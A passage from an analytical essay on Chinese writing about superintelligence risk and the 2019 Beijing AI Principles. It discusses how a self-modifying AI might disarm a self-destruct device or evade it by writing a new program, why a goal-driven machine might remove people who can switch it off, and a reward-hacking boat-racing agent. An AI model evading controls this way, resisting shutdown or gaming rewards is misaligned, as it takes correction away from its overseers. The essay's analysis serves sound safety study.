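Tingyang Zhao argues that existing machines follow rules but can't step outside them to judge the whole system. A machine that invented a language as rich as a human one could overcome this limit, because it could describe, reinterpret and rewrite every program it ran. Xuejian Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, shows that Zhao develops this step in a 2022 book, where he ties it to self-consciousness and free will. In his view, a machine with these could change both its own programs and society's rules to suit its needs. It would be something like a god to people, who would lose their place in the world. Zhao calls the result an "irremediable" end of humanity,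 or at least of human history.

For Zhao, the catastrophe is that people no longer decide what happens to them, even if nobody dies. If that loss is permanent, it still counts as an existential risk. But Huang Tiejun, who hoped that people might join in a superbrain's evolution, could accept nearly every step of Zhao's argument and still deny that the outcome was a loss.

The weak step in Zhao's argument is the one from rewriting programs to self-consciousness. A program can alter itself or another program without any concept of what it is. If self-rewriting is the danger, consciousness doesn't matter, and people who watch for signs of consciousness may miss a machine that has already become hard to correct. The argument also barely covers a machine that never questions its rules and does terrible damage by following them.

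### Three conditions for safety

Zhao's essay goes further than most Chinese writing of the time because he sets out three conditions that would have to be met for superintelligence to be safe: abundant energy, a self-destruct device and a new world order.

Zhao wants practically boundless energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and machines have no scarce supply to fight over. This would remove one motive for conflict, but probably not for long unless the machines' demand had a limit. As an illustration (not Zhao's), sunlight brings the Earth roughly 10,000 times as much energy as people use. If machines started at today's human consumption and doubled it every year, they would need all of that sunlight within 14 years.

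Energy isn't the only possible cause of conflict either. People can switch a machine off, which gives almost any machine with a goal a reason to remove them, however much electricity it has. Cheap energy could increase the risk by letting a dangerous system grow faster. The condition makes more sense as a way to calm rivalry among governments, which isn't the conflict Zhao had in mind.

**Self-destruction.** Zhao wants designers to build in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own programming. The proposal follows from his argument, since he thinks people lose control when an AI modifies itself, and it is specific enough for an engineer to criticise.

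Designers would first have to decide what counts as a modification. Learning systems change their internal settings whenever they learn, so a bomb that reacted to every change would destroy any useful system. Designers would have to protect a core part of the program and let the rest change. The smaller the protected part, the more a system could change without setting off the bomb. It could also leave its own program untouched and write a new one elsewhere without a bomb.

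Zhao's own account has a further problem. The machine he fears can reinterpret every program it runs, including the bomb, so the bomb has to go off at the first attempt, before the machine understands it well enough to disarm it. Designers might achieve this, and they could rehearse it on weaker systems, but success there is poor evidence about a machine that can work out what the test is for.

Even a perfect bomb would not stop the machine Bostrom describes. That machine has the wrong goal from the start, so it doesn't need to change its programming, and only such a change would trigger the bomb. Du Yanyong had proposed a cruder limit in the same journal in 2016, restricting how intelligent AI systems could become and where people could use them. This would remove benefits along with dangers, but it would at least apply to a machine that never rewrites itself.

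**World order.** Zhao's remaining political condition is a world system he calls *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), which includes every country and serves interests that everyone shares. In the 2022 book he argues that only such a system could manage the risks of technology, because only a global authority could restrain capital and power and limit high-risk behaviour everywhere.

A world authority is the least practical condition, but it would partly address the hardest problem, which is getting every laboratory to comply. A self-destruct device protects people only if every laboratory installs it, and a laboratory that refuses may gain an advantage over the others. Liu Yidong had found the same weakness in bans on dangerous research.

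Recent diplomacy gives Zhao's view some support. Wang Yanyu recounts that in July 2018 about 2,400 researchers from more than 90 countries signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous weapons, and the meeting produced only non-binding recommendations. In August 2019 the UN's group of government experts asked only that such weapons comply with international humanitarian law.

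This shows that existing arrangements are weak, but it doesn't show that only *tianxia* could work. A treaty among the few states able to build a superintelligence would be narrower and much easier to reach. If a single world authority made a bad decision about AI, no rival power could resist it. Zhao's proposal also requires the world to reorganise before anyone builds a superintelligence, and a government that expects to build one first has little reason to wait.

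If the world had an authority that could enforce the self-destruct rule everywhere, that authority could simply forbid superintelligence. The energy and the bomb would then be safeguards against anyone breaking the ban. Without such an authority, neither is likely to be enough.

### Strong AI without consciousness

Wang Yanyu's August 2020 paper on AI risk drops the part of Zhao's argument that is easiest to attack. Wang distinguishes two kinds of strong AI. "Strong AI 1" becomes conscious at some moment and sets out to control people. He thinks this is unattainable and more a philosophical idea than a scientific one. "Strong AI 2" need not be conscious, but it can adjust its goals, replace them or form entirely new ones, and then act on them.

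Wang Yanyu's case against strong AI 1 is thin. It rests mainly on the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming, who said that brain science studies structure and local functions and can't yet explain how biology produces consciousness and wisdom. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers could soon make a conscious machine on purpose, but it doesn't show that they never could, or that one couldn't arise by accident, since consciousness evolved without anyone understanding it. The rest of Wang's argument doesn't depend on this case.

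Strong AI 2 covers a case that Zhou Zhihua's definition had left out, that of an unconscious system that starts to set its own goals. Wang Yanyu thought such a system likely, given enough time, because AI researchers were trying to achieve greater autonomy and self-improvement.

He also answered researchers who said the technology was too weak to worry about. Until about 2010, he argued, most AI followed rules that people had written and couldn't learn, so talk of strong AI was guesswork. Deep learning changed this by producing systems that find patterns themselves and keep learning, and whose inner workings people struggle to understand.

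Wang Yanyu lists seven routes to strong AI 2 and gives real examples for most of them, but the examples are much less persuasive than the distinction they are meant to support.

| Route | Example | What the example involves |
|---|---|---|
| From partly to fully independent decisions | A South Korean gun turret that can in principle work without a person | Freedom to act on a goal that its makers chose |
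| AIs that interact and evolve together | Toyota's 2019 "fleet learning", in which one robot passes its experience to the others | Shared skills |
| Devices that learn directly from their users | None | Changes that the developer may never see |
| Repeated self-improvement | Google's AutoML, 2017 | An automated search for better AI designs |
| Mutation of behaviour | A robot, Promobot IR77, that twice tried to "escape" its laboratory in 2016 | A machine that moved where nobody wanted it |
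| A "seed AI" with its own framework of goals | Hod Lipson's 2019 robot, which models itself | A robot's picture of its own body |
| Biological AI or an artificial brain | Artificial memories in animals, and an artificial brain that gives off faint electrical signals | Laboratory biology |

The escaping robot is the weakest of these examples. News reports at the time described a wheeled machine that rolled out through a gate someone had left open, and some people suspected a publicity stunt. Nothing suggests that it had formed a goal of leaving. The gun turret is a serious weapon but a poor example of new goals, because a landmine also kills without human approval. The biological examples don't involve an AI system.

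AutoML is more relevant, though Wang Yanyu overstates its abilities when he says it could invent new AI systems entirely free of human control. Engineers chose the task, the measure of success and the range of designs it could search. But it showed that software could take over part of the work of designing software, which is how an intelligence explosion would have to begin. Similarly, the self-model in Lipson's robot was new, but researchers decided what the robot should do with it.

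The paper gives no example of devices that learn from their users, but this may be the most useful route on its list. If a system keeps learning after its release without reporting back, people are no longer using the system that the developer tested. This is a problem even without assuming that the system wants to escape.

Wang Yanyu is also loose about what counts as AI in his examples of past losses of control. He includes an industrial robot that crushed a technician at a German factory in 2015, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which an automatic system misread a sensor and overrode the pilots. Both were failures of automation, and in the crash the pilots were unable to take back control, but neither machine had learned anything or changed its goals. He also cites a robot that refused orders when it sensed danger to itself, but a researcher had programmed it to do so.

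His best example is among these present-day failures, though he makes little of it. OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it with points. The program earned more points by circling than by racing, so it kept circling even as its boat caught fire and hit other boats. It was pursuing the reward it was given, not a goal it had invented, but that reward didn't match what the researchers wanted.

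This case doesn't fit neatly under strong AI 2. Wang Yanyu defines that mainly by the ability to form new goals, although he adds that its goals and behaviour depart from the logic of the original design. The boat's goal stayed the same, but its behaviour departed from what its designers intended. A much more capable system with the same fault would be the machine Bostrom describes, and neither Zhao's self-destruct device nor monitoring for new goals would catch it.

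### Taking risk out of ethics

Wang Yanyu wrote the paper largely to criticize how Chinese scholars handled the subject. He thought they mixed AI risk with AI ethics and so studied neither properly. They wrote about data, algorithms and information security, or about one area at a time, such as crime, ideology or national security. Hardly anyone studied the dangers together, and he wanted a separate field called "AI risk studies" or "machine risk studies" (机器风险学).

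He objected to treating the risk as a matter of ethics because ethics lacks force. By his count, organisations around the world had issued more than 70 sets of AI ethics rules, but most gave little practical detail and set neither firm limits nor punishments. Readers take such rules as encouragement. He thought that putting a threat to human survival in the same category made people take it less seriously.

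Wang Yanyu expected little restraint from companies or individual scientists. Google withdrew from Project Maven, an American military AI project, after its employees protested, but Amazon kept promoting its image recognition to the Pentagon and Microsoft signed contracts for cloud services. When Joseph Redmon, who created a widely used image-recognition system, left the field over its military and privacy uses, another researcher replied that people shouldn't stop their work because it might do harm. Wang thought most scientists would agree with the reply. If he was right, Zhou Zhihua's plea for restraint is less likely to succeed.

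He proposed that the new field start from the harm a technology could do and draw red lines around some kinds of research. Those who crossed them could lose their funding, pay fines or face prosecution. Specialist organisations would track accidents, forecast future dangers and publish regular "roadmaps" of AI risk, with particular attention to strong AI 2. His first step was much smaller than *tianxia*. Two or three companies could start with rules they would actually follow, without worldwide agreement.

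The complaint is fair, but a complete separation wouldn't work, because deciding which harms are bad enough to justify a ban is an ethical question. Another philosopher, Wang Tianen, took up the ethical side in 2020. According to Hou's summary, Wang Tianen followed Bostrom in treating AI as an existential risk and found theoretical and practical difficulties in giving a machine moral rules or human values. People can't settle which values they should hold themselves, let alone which ones to give a machine. This is the alignment problem, and Wang Yanyu's field would have to deal with it too.

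Wang Tianen hoped that a future super-AI might help to answer questions about values. That seems circular, because people would have to trust the machine's values before they could trust its advice about them. Wang Yanyu avoided this circularity because he said very little about how to build a safe machine. He had a reasonable plan for regulating a dangerous technology, but his technical proposals were for forecasting and monitoring. They didn't address the central technical problem of how to keep a system's goals fixed or make sure that people can correct it.

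### Keeping up with machines, or befriending them

Some philosophers focused less on controlling advanced machines than on changing people, or changing how people saw the machines. In *From A Man-Machine Relationship to Inter Human Relations*, Cheng Guangyun (2019), of Capital Normal University, wanted to define people by what they do rather than by some inner essence. On that definition, a robot that did what people do, and that nobody controlled, would be a new kind of human, and dealing with it would be a matter of relations between humans.

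Cheng didn't think such robots existed. He said AI still imitated the functions of human thought, not its structure. If such robots did appear, he saw three ways for "natural" people to avoid being overtaken, replaced and eliminated. People could restart their own evolution, live in parallel with the robots, or merge with them. He added that human supremacy isn't self-evident.

Zhao and Wang Yanyu regard a machine outside human control as a failure, whereas Cheng sees it as closer to an adult, whom nobody else is supposed to control. If he is right, a self-destruct device like Zhao's begins to look like a threat to kill someone for changing their mind. But Cheng's conclusion depends entirely on the functional definition. A machine could do everything that people do and still not need them, in which case humans and robots would live in parallel only as long as the robots allowed it.

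Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, also looks to human evolution in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of AI"). He accepts that a superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even destroy humanity. He criticises popular opinion for despairing about what AI will do while denying that human nature must change. He argues that people have always raised their own abilities by making tools and must now promote their own evolution deliberately, which he sees as grounds for optimism.

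Optimism of this kind depends on people improving about as fast as machines do, and Hawking had told his Beijing audience that they wouldn't. A human generation takes around 25 years, while engineers can replace a computer program overnight. Even with gene editing, which Han discusses alongside AI, people would still have to wait for children to grow up. Merging with machines might be quicker, but most of the improvement would then be in the machine part, and people would still need to know whether they could trust it.

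Peng Guoxiang, a scholar of Confucian thought, offered a different kind of reassurance in 2020. He argued that people fear conscious AI because they put humanity at the centre of everything and regard machines as tools. Drawing on the old idea that all things form one body, he suggested treating a conscious AI as a human-like creature that might become a friend. That could be good advice if such a machine cared how people treated it, but this would depend on how its makers built it, not on people's goodwill.

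Fang Xudong came closer to the problem of control while criticising the philosopher JeeLoo Liu. Liu had proposed rules for robots based on Confucian virtues, starting with loyalty to an assigned role, and wanted robots not to act beyond that role. Fang replied that a robot that never acted on its own judgement would be so limited that it would hardly count as AI. He was objecting to a proposal in robot ethics, but the dilemma also applies to superintelligence. People want a machine that can handle situations they didn't foresee, but they can't be sure what it will do in those situations.

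### Yuan Wei's Marxist reply

Yuan Wei (2021), in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("AI: to rule or to serve humanity?"), rejects the idea that machines could take over. Yuan, who taught at Sun Yat-sen University's School of Marxism, thinks people who fear a takeover unknowingly assume that AI is a kind of human being, and he tries to show that it isn't.

Yuan's test is practice (实践), the Marxist term for purposeful activity that changes the world. Marx wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee, because the architect builds the house in the mind first. Yuan says AI has no such purpose and only carries out instructions. He counts machine learning as an indirect way of carrying them out, because the algorithm fixes in advance how and what the machine can learn. In his view, AI can't create anything beyond its rules. He also says it doesn't know what it is doing; AlphaGo, for example,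 beat Lee Sedol without knowing it was playing Go.

Yuan supports his argument with the American philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese. The man follows written rules for matching symbols, and his answers are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. Yuan concludes that AI is a product of human powers, a "machine 2.0", and can't surpass people in every respect, rule them or destroy them.

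Nearly all of these claims could be true of the machines of 2021, and the conclusion still wouldn't follow. The man in Searle's room gives correct answers without understanding them, and if those answers were orders to a bank or a missile battery, his ignorance wouldn't protect anyone. A virus can kill millions without purpose or understanding. A program can also carry out its instructions and still do something its designers didn't intend, as the boat-racing program did. Yuan shows at most that AI wouldn't rule people as a human tyrant does.

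The second half of Yuan's argument is stronger. If AI is a tool, its effects depend on who owns it and what they want from it, and therefore on the mode of production. Under capitalism, he expects mass unemployment in mental as well as manual work, and a small elite that uses technology to upgrade itself and dominate everyone else. He also expects capitalist states to keep going to war over their interests, and thinks AI combined with nuclear weapons could lead humanity to destroy itself. He says this is the real reason for Hawking's fear of extinction.

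Yuan therefore allows that AI could play a part in human extinction, but denies that the machine would be the cause. His claim has much in common with those of the other writers. Liu Yidong blamed the tie between science and the market for the growth of dangerous knowledge, Wang Yanyu described companies that couldn't resist military money, and Zhao wanted a world order that could restrain capital. Competition gives a developer a reason to release a system before anyone understands it, whether or not the system has purposes of its own.

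Yuan's remedy is socialism. He allows that people in a socialist society might still misuse AI, but thinks the risks would be much smaller, controllable and no threat to human survival. He concludes that China therefore has an "incomparable" institutional advantage. This is the least convincing part of his argument. Public ownership doesn't stop engineers from making mistakes, such as giving a system a faulty goal. Even if Yuan were right about socialism at home, China would still be exposed to the dangerous weapons he expects capitalist countries to build. His argument gives China good reason to seek international limits on AI, but he ends by recommending that it seize the opportunity to develop the technology.

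Other Marxist scholars gave similar diagnoses. Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("AI's civilising role and the paradoxes of its development"), warns that AI under capitalism leaves people "enslaved by things" and says that only public ownership offers a way out. The phrase refers to Marx's idea that when capital controls production, the things people make, such as power looms, come to dominate them. It does not refer to a machine takeover.

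### How much they talked to one another

Yuan at least names an opponent, quoting Zhao's line about the end of humanity near the beginning, next to Hawking, as an example of the fear he wants to correct. But he doesn't discuss Zhao's three conditions, and most of his evidence is about existing machines. Zhao largely agrees with him about those, including that present AI has no subjectivity. They disagree about whether a future machine could acquire it, and Yuan mostly settles that question by definition. He also doesn't mention Cheng, whose article on whether a robot could count as human had appeared two years earlier in the same journal, the Journal of Dialectics of Nature.

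Wang Yanyu draws heavily on his colleague Liu Yidong and on foreign writers, including Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, who set out how an intelligence explosion might happen. He doesn't discuss Zhao, whose essay had come out two years earlier, or the exchange between Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun. Zhou would have agreed with him about the dangers but disagreed about whether ordinary AI research leads to them.

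Chinese philosophers could argue closely with one another when they shared a text. Hou describes two detailed Chinese replies to JeeLoo Liu's rules for Confucian robots, which covered how to read the classics and whether trolley problems are a good basis for ethics. Hou's survey, which runs from July 2017 to January 2021, describes no comparable exchange about superintelligence. Several authors started from Bostrom and then developed separate arguments. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, finds that Chinese essays on AI ethics refer to Western philosophy very often, while European and North American authors show little interest in Chinese traditions, although Zhao's essay was an exception in getting attention in Oxford.

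Humanities scholars met AI researchers mostly at events. In July 2017 Wen Hui Bao billed its round table as a fierce debate between two humanities scholars, Jiang Xiaoyuan and Yu Hai, and two natural scientists, Lin Longnian and Wei Hui. Later the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence's ethics committee and a research centre at Peking University held a joint forum in Hangzhou. The forum was not about superintelligence. Its main question, according to the Berggruen Research Center's *Ethics in Digital Governance*, was how to apply widely accepted principles, such as privacy, safety and transparency, in technology and culture.

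The committee's head, the roboticist Chen Xiaoping, did more than most to cross the divide. He wrote for a leading philosophy journal in 2020, and Wang Yanyu cites his proposals to use science to predict AI's dangers and to ban particular technologies where necessary. In December 2019 Chen said he thought it impossible for AI to rule humanity in the short term, but that people must face the risk in the long term, through objective research rather than speculation. He discounted the short-term fear partly because it hadn't come from AI specialists. Yet the AI specialists Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun had written almost two years earlier that strong AI could threaten humanity.

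## The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 and their clause on superintelligence

Zhao Tingyang, Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun had written about superintelligence or strong AI as individuals. On 25 May 2019 a group of Chinese institutions endorsed the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Beijing AI Principles), 15 short paragraphs on how people should develop, use and govern AI. The last paragraph encourages research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence.

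### Who wrote the principles and who endorsed them

Zeng Yi, who ran the 2021 survey of Chinese opinion on strong AI, led the drafting of the principles. He was a professor of brain-inspired intelligence at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the Berggruen Institute's profile page, *Yi Zeng*, also lists him as director of BAAI's research centre on AI ethics and governance. A 2019 report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, calls him the director of BAAI itself, but Huang Tiejun was its dean.

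BAAI, which led the release, was six months old. According to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), Beijing's science commission and the government of Haidian, the city's university district, founded it in November 2018. The science ministry and several universities and companies supported it.

Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the principles on the day of release. So did an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance. TechNode lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the endorsers, but Xinhua says only that the alliance involved "firms like" them. Endorsement through a trade body would be a weaker commitment than if the companies had signed the principles themselves.

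The endorsers of the Beijing AI Principles promised little. The text is presented as "an initiative", and none of its 15 principles requires an endorser to report on its work, accept an inspection or change anything by a given date. There is no penalty for ignoring them, so every endorser could have carried on exactly as before.

The principles' official status is harder to judge. A reader commenting on an AI safety forum post, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, pointed out that "Beijing" here didn't mean the national government. TechNode agreed that this was not a central government document, but thought the science ministry had very likely approved it, since the ministry backs BAAI. Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, counted the principles among China's government-endorsed texts in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation.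 MERICS, a German research institute on China, reserved the label "most official" for the national principles that the ministry's expert committee issued the following month. The Beijing text is best treated as a pledge that research institutes made, probably with the ministry's knowledge and without its objection.

### What the clause asks for

Seven of the principles are about research and development, three about use and five about governance. The two-sentence clause on superintelligence is the last governance principle, "Long-term Planning". The Beijing AI Principles recommend encouraging "continuous research" on the "potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and considering "strategic designs" that would keep AI good for society and nature permanently.

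The clause is weakly worded. It calls for encouraging research rather than doing or funding it, and for considering a design rather than adopting one. It also doesn't specify who should do either. The Beijing AI Principles are more direct under "Be Responsible", which tells "researchers and developers" to take "concrete actions" to reduce the risks of their products. They therefore give a company that sells a biased hiring program a clearer responsibility than a laboratory trying to build a superintelligence.

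The clause sets no budget or deadline and does not mention extinction or people losing control. It also doesn't explain how superintelligence might cause harm. "Strategic designs" could mean a way of building safe machines, a national plan or a treaty. Zhou Zhihua had asked his colleagues not to pursue strong AI at all, but the clause doesn't discourage anyone from building it.

The clause is vague in Chinese too. In notes titled *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp, who worked from the Chinese original, found no significant difference between the two versions apart from some mistranslations. The following month, official wording from the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019) was very similar. It also asked for continuing research (持续开展研究) on potential risks (潜在风险), but referred to "more advanced AI" (更高级人工智能) where the Beijing principles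 had named AGI and superintelligence.

"Augmented intelligence" is the odd item on the list because it usually refers to software that helps people think. Companies like the phrase because it sounds harmless. IBM, for example, had stressed that its systems would "augment human intelligence" and would not realistically become conscious. Zeng had something much stranger in mind. A diagram in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng 2020), his slides for a November 2020 talk, shows machines becoming more human while humans become more mechanical. They meet as "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings", and the same three terms as in the clause appear under that label.

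*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), a sequel from just after the cut-off, has a similar outlook and says that ordinary humans will probably no longer be the most intelligent beings. If the Beijing clause is read in the same way, it also covers people who merge with machines. Huang Tiejun had looked forward to something like this merger, and the clause at least calls for research on what might go wrong.

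This background also makes the clause's goal, that AI stay beneficial "to society and nature", seem less simple. Someone who expects machines to become members of society might accept an outcome that is good for society but bad for the humans in it. But it would be unfair to read the whole document that way, because another principle is that AI research should serve humanity and conform to human values.

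### Control, races and rules that keep pace

Three other principles bear on the subject. "Control Risks" calls for continuous efforts to improve the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems, with the stated purpose of protecting data, the system itself and its surroundings. It treats controllability as a matter of good engineering. A developer could satisfy it with a well-tested delivery robot, and it does not mention systems that might resist correction.

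The principle on "Harmony and Cooperation" calls for cooperation across organisations, regions and the world "so as to avoid malicious AI race". It is useful that Chinese universities and an industry alliance endorsed this, because rivalry can push developers to release a dangerous system too early. But the principle doesn't define a malicious race, so nearly any competitor could claim that it applied to someone else. A company that hurries because its rivals are hurrying has no malice, but it may still skip its safety tests.

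Under "Adaptation and Moderation", the Beijing AI Principles call for governance that matches the state of AI's development, partly to avoid hindering proper use. This is sensible for most products. It could be a bad rule for superintelligence, because if Hawking was right about how fast a machine might improve itself, measures matched to current systems would come too late for later ones. Only the long-term clause calls for preparing in advance, through research and unspecified designs.

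### Where the clause came from

Most of the clause's wording had already appeared in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), which compared 27 sets of AI principles from around the world. Thirteen came from academics and non-profit or professional bodies, four from governments and ten from companies.

The researchers chose ten topics, such as privacy, fairness and safety, and gave each a list of keywords. The list for AGI and superintelligence started with only three terms, "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". Software that measures how similar words are in meaning then suggested more terms for the lists, such as "unfair" for fairness. If any term on a topic's list appeared anywhere in a set of principles, they marked the topic as covered.

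One set covered all ten topics, but most didn't cover AGI or superintelligence. The method is crude because a single word counts as coverage, and a company that promised to build AGI would score the same as one that warned against it. But such a method is more likely to overstate attention than to understate it, so the finding that most of the texts lacked any coverage is fairly solid.

The paper ends with suggestions for people who write principles, including one headed "Long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Under it, Zeng and colleagues argue that long-term planning would allow "arrangements for potential risks in advance". The Beijing clause very likely came from this suggestion, since it also covers planning, strategic design and potential risks, and Zeng led the drafting of both documents. The 2018 version is slightly stronger, because making arrangements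 in advance goes further than encouraging research.

The science ministry was also involved. A research centre under it supported the 2018 paper through a project on the social ethics of AI. A ministry-funded project had therefore produced a written recommendation to plan for superintelligence six months before the Beijing release, though this doesn't mean that officials had asked for anything on the subject.

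The paper's other main proposal was to move from "human-centered" principles to "harmonious" ones. It argued that existing texts ignored how human society was changing, and that principles should consider both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". Zeng's own Harmonious AI Principles, also from 2018, were the only Chinese entry among the 27. In his paper's comparison, they touched on eight of the ten topics, ranking joint seventh for breadth, but gave little detail and ranked only sixteenth by keyword count.

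In the Beijing text this idea became "Optimizing Symbiosis", the philosophy people are supposed to use to cope with AI's impact. According to Gal, Zeng explained that it refers to harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which all forms of life evolve together without competing. In his 2020 slides Zeng traces it to Confucius and presents it alongside the Japanese idea of *wa* and the African idea of *ubuntu*. He also distinguishes views of AI as a tool, as a partner, and as a competitor or enemy, and seems to attribute the last view to most Western countries.

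The philosophy may explain why the clause doesn't mention loss of control. Somebody who hopes for a partnership with future machines will worry about whether the relationship goes well, and may find talk of control hostile. On his research page, Zeng gives his long-term goal as building artificial brains "with or beyond human-level intelligence" for a society of humans and AI. Alternatively, the wording may be mild because several universities and an industry alliance had to agree on it. I know of no record of the drafting that would show which explanation is right.

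### Asilomar, the OECD and the European Union

The obvious foreign comparison is the *Asilomar AI Principles*, 23 statements from a 2017 conference in California organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Five of them are about "longer-term issues".

| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | Beijing, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Develop it only for widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity | Encourage research on its potential risks |
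| Existential risk | Plan for it and reduce it, in proportion to the expected impact | No mention |
| AI that improves or copies itself | Strict safety and control measures | No mention |
| Races | Developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety | Cooperate to avoid a "malicious" race |
| Research money | Investment in AI should come with funding for research on beneficial use | No mention |
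| Augmented humans | No mention | Encourage research on the risks |

The Asilomar AI Principles are stronger than the Beijing AI Principles on nearly every point. They are no more binding, and neither text gives a budget or a deadline. But the Asilomar AI Principles say that existential risks "must" be subject to planning, and they identify a particular mechanism, rapid self-improvement, that needs control.

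The Asilomar principles are the first item in Zeng's 2018 list, and his paper mentions their warning about self-improvement in a discussion of ambiguous words. He and his colleagues also noted there that "race", in the sense of an arms race, belongs under the topic of collaboration, and the Beijing drafters likewise put the AI race in their paragraph on cooperation. Ignorance therefore can't be the reason the Beijing text leaves out the self-improvement warning.

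Other Chinese readers may have read the Asilomar principles in a less reliable translation. A bilingual copy on a computer science site at Shanghai Jiao Tong University gets one of the long-term principles almost backwards. In English, the principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's future capabilities, which means not assuming that AI will stop improving at some convenient point. The Chinese version is instead about not assuming too high a limit (过高假设), which is what a sceptic might say. The same translator translated "existential" well, as risks that concern whether humanity survives or perishes (有关人类存亡的风险), so the Beijing drafters had a plain Chinese phrase available if they had wanted one.

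The Beijing clause looks bolder than the government-backed texts of that spring. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, released its AI principles on 22 May 2019, three days before the Beijing launch. TechNode found the OECD principles bland and thought the Beijing principles had more substance, partly because they acknowledged the risks of AGI and superintelligence. In April, the European Union's expert group had published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. They include a short passage on long-term concerns, with a footnote saying that some people count AGI and superintelligence among these and that many others find them unrealistic.

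Gal was wrong to call the Beijing text's long-term outlook unique among global principles, at least if Asilomar counts, but it was unusual among texts with some government support. The OECD's principles had much more authority because national governments had adopted them, but such a clause is easier to include when no government has to answer for it.

### Was it written for foreigners?

Many readers overlooked the clause. Xinhua's English report mentions privacy, jobs, diversity and sustainable development, but not AGI or superintelligence. The blogger greentfrapp wrote a line of explanation for most of the principles, but gave only the heading, "Long-term planning", for this one.

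Foreign coverage focused mostly on whether China was sincere. MIT Technology Review found the principles "remarkably similar" to those of Western companies and governments, and wondered whether they signalled a willingness to rethink how China used AI. The law firm CMS expressed suspicion in the title of its 2019 piece, *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* TechNode's writer believed the drafters were acting in good faith but found the text hard to take seriously while the state was using AI for mass surveillance of particular ethnic groups.

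Packt Hub, a technology site, collected reactions from Twitter. Şerife Wong wrote that AI was already violating privacy, dignity and autonomy in Xinjiang, which ruled out most of the section on research and development, and joked, "So it's just for AGI?" The long-term clause was about the only one that nobody could yet accuse China of breaking. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology, drew attention to the phrase "a community of common destiny" in the preamble, a slogan of Xi Jinping's foreign policy.

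greentfrapp made the charge about foreign readers most directly. The existence of an official English translation suggested an international audience, and the brief, general style might mean that the authors hadn't put in much effort.

The principles were meant to reach foreign readers, but that doesn't make them insincere. Zeng told Xinhua that they reflected "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". TechNode saw this as a merit, because Tencent and Baidu had discussed their own AI principles mostly in Chinese, and few people abroad had heard of them.

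There is also reason to think the long-term clause was sincere. If the drafters had only wanted to look respectable abroad, they could have copied what Western companies and governments were publishing, most of which, according to Zeng's own comparison, left out AGI and superintelligence. He included the subject anyway, after arguing for it the year before. Three weeks later, the national expert committee kept a version of the idea in a Chinese text, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because Zeng sat on that committee too. The evidence supports Zeng's sincerity quite well, but we can infer much less from it about the universities and companies, which had nothing to lose from the clause.

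The surveillance argument is a serious objection to the principles on privacy and consent. It is weaker against the long-term clause, since a government can spy on its citizens and still not want to lose control of an AI system. It does show that an endorsement meant little when it conflicted with something the state wanted.

### What BAAI did about it

BAAI had enough money to start research on AGI risk. ChinAI's dispatch from the academy's first conference, in autumn 2019, describes a plan to fund 300 AI scholars, chosen over three years, with about $71,000 each per year. If all 300 were funded at once, the total would be about $21 million a year. But the scheme was meant to attract top talent and produce fundamental breakthroughs in AI. Jeffrey Ding, who edits ChinAI, doubted that BAAI was adding much to leading technical research, though he made an exception for its work on ethics and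 safety.

Zeng's slides of November 2020 are the best guide to that work. The academy had surveyed 1,137 people about privacy during the COVID-19 pandemic and written a set of principles on AI for children, which MERICS (2021) dates to September 2020. There was a cooperation network on AI and the UN's sustainable development goals, and Zeng's comparison of AI principles had grown from 27 sets to at least 76. He also discussed cameras that read pupils' emotions in class and scheduling software that pushed delivery riders to ride dangerously fast.

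Most of this work carries out other parts of the Beijing AI Principles, such as the call for more detailed guidelines in particular fields. Zeng did quote the American mathematician Norbert Wiener alongside the case of the delivery riders. Wiener wrote in 1960 that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. The riders are a fair example of this, which is the alignment problem. But AGI and superintelligence appear in the slides as part of a vision of the future, and none of the projects is about their risks.

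Zeng was meanwhile working on AGI itself. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, credits him with leading both the "drafting and grounding" of the Beijing principles and a brain-inspired design "towards Artificial General Intelligence". By the end of 2020, his published work shows much more progress on how to make AGI than on the research his own clause had encouraged, though someone who builds such systems may well be better placed to see what could go wrong with them.

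The clause is therefore a mention, the first of the four steps. It does not explain how the harm would happen, assign anyone a duty, or start the research it calls for. People connected with BAAI took up the call in 2021, with Zeng's survey and the paper that Huang Tiejun wrote with Liu and colleagues, though BAAI contributed to the paper mainly through Huang, its dean.

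## Government documents on keeping AI under control, 2017 to 2022

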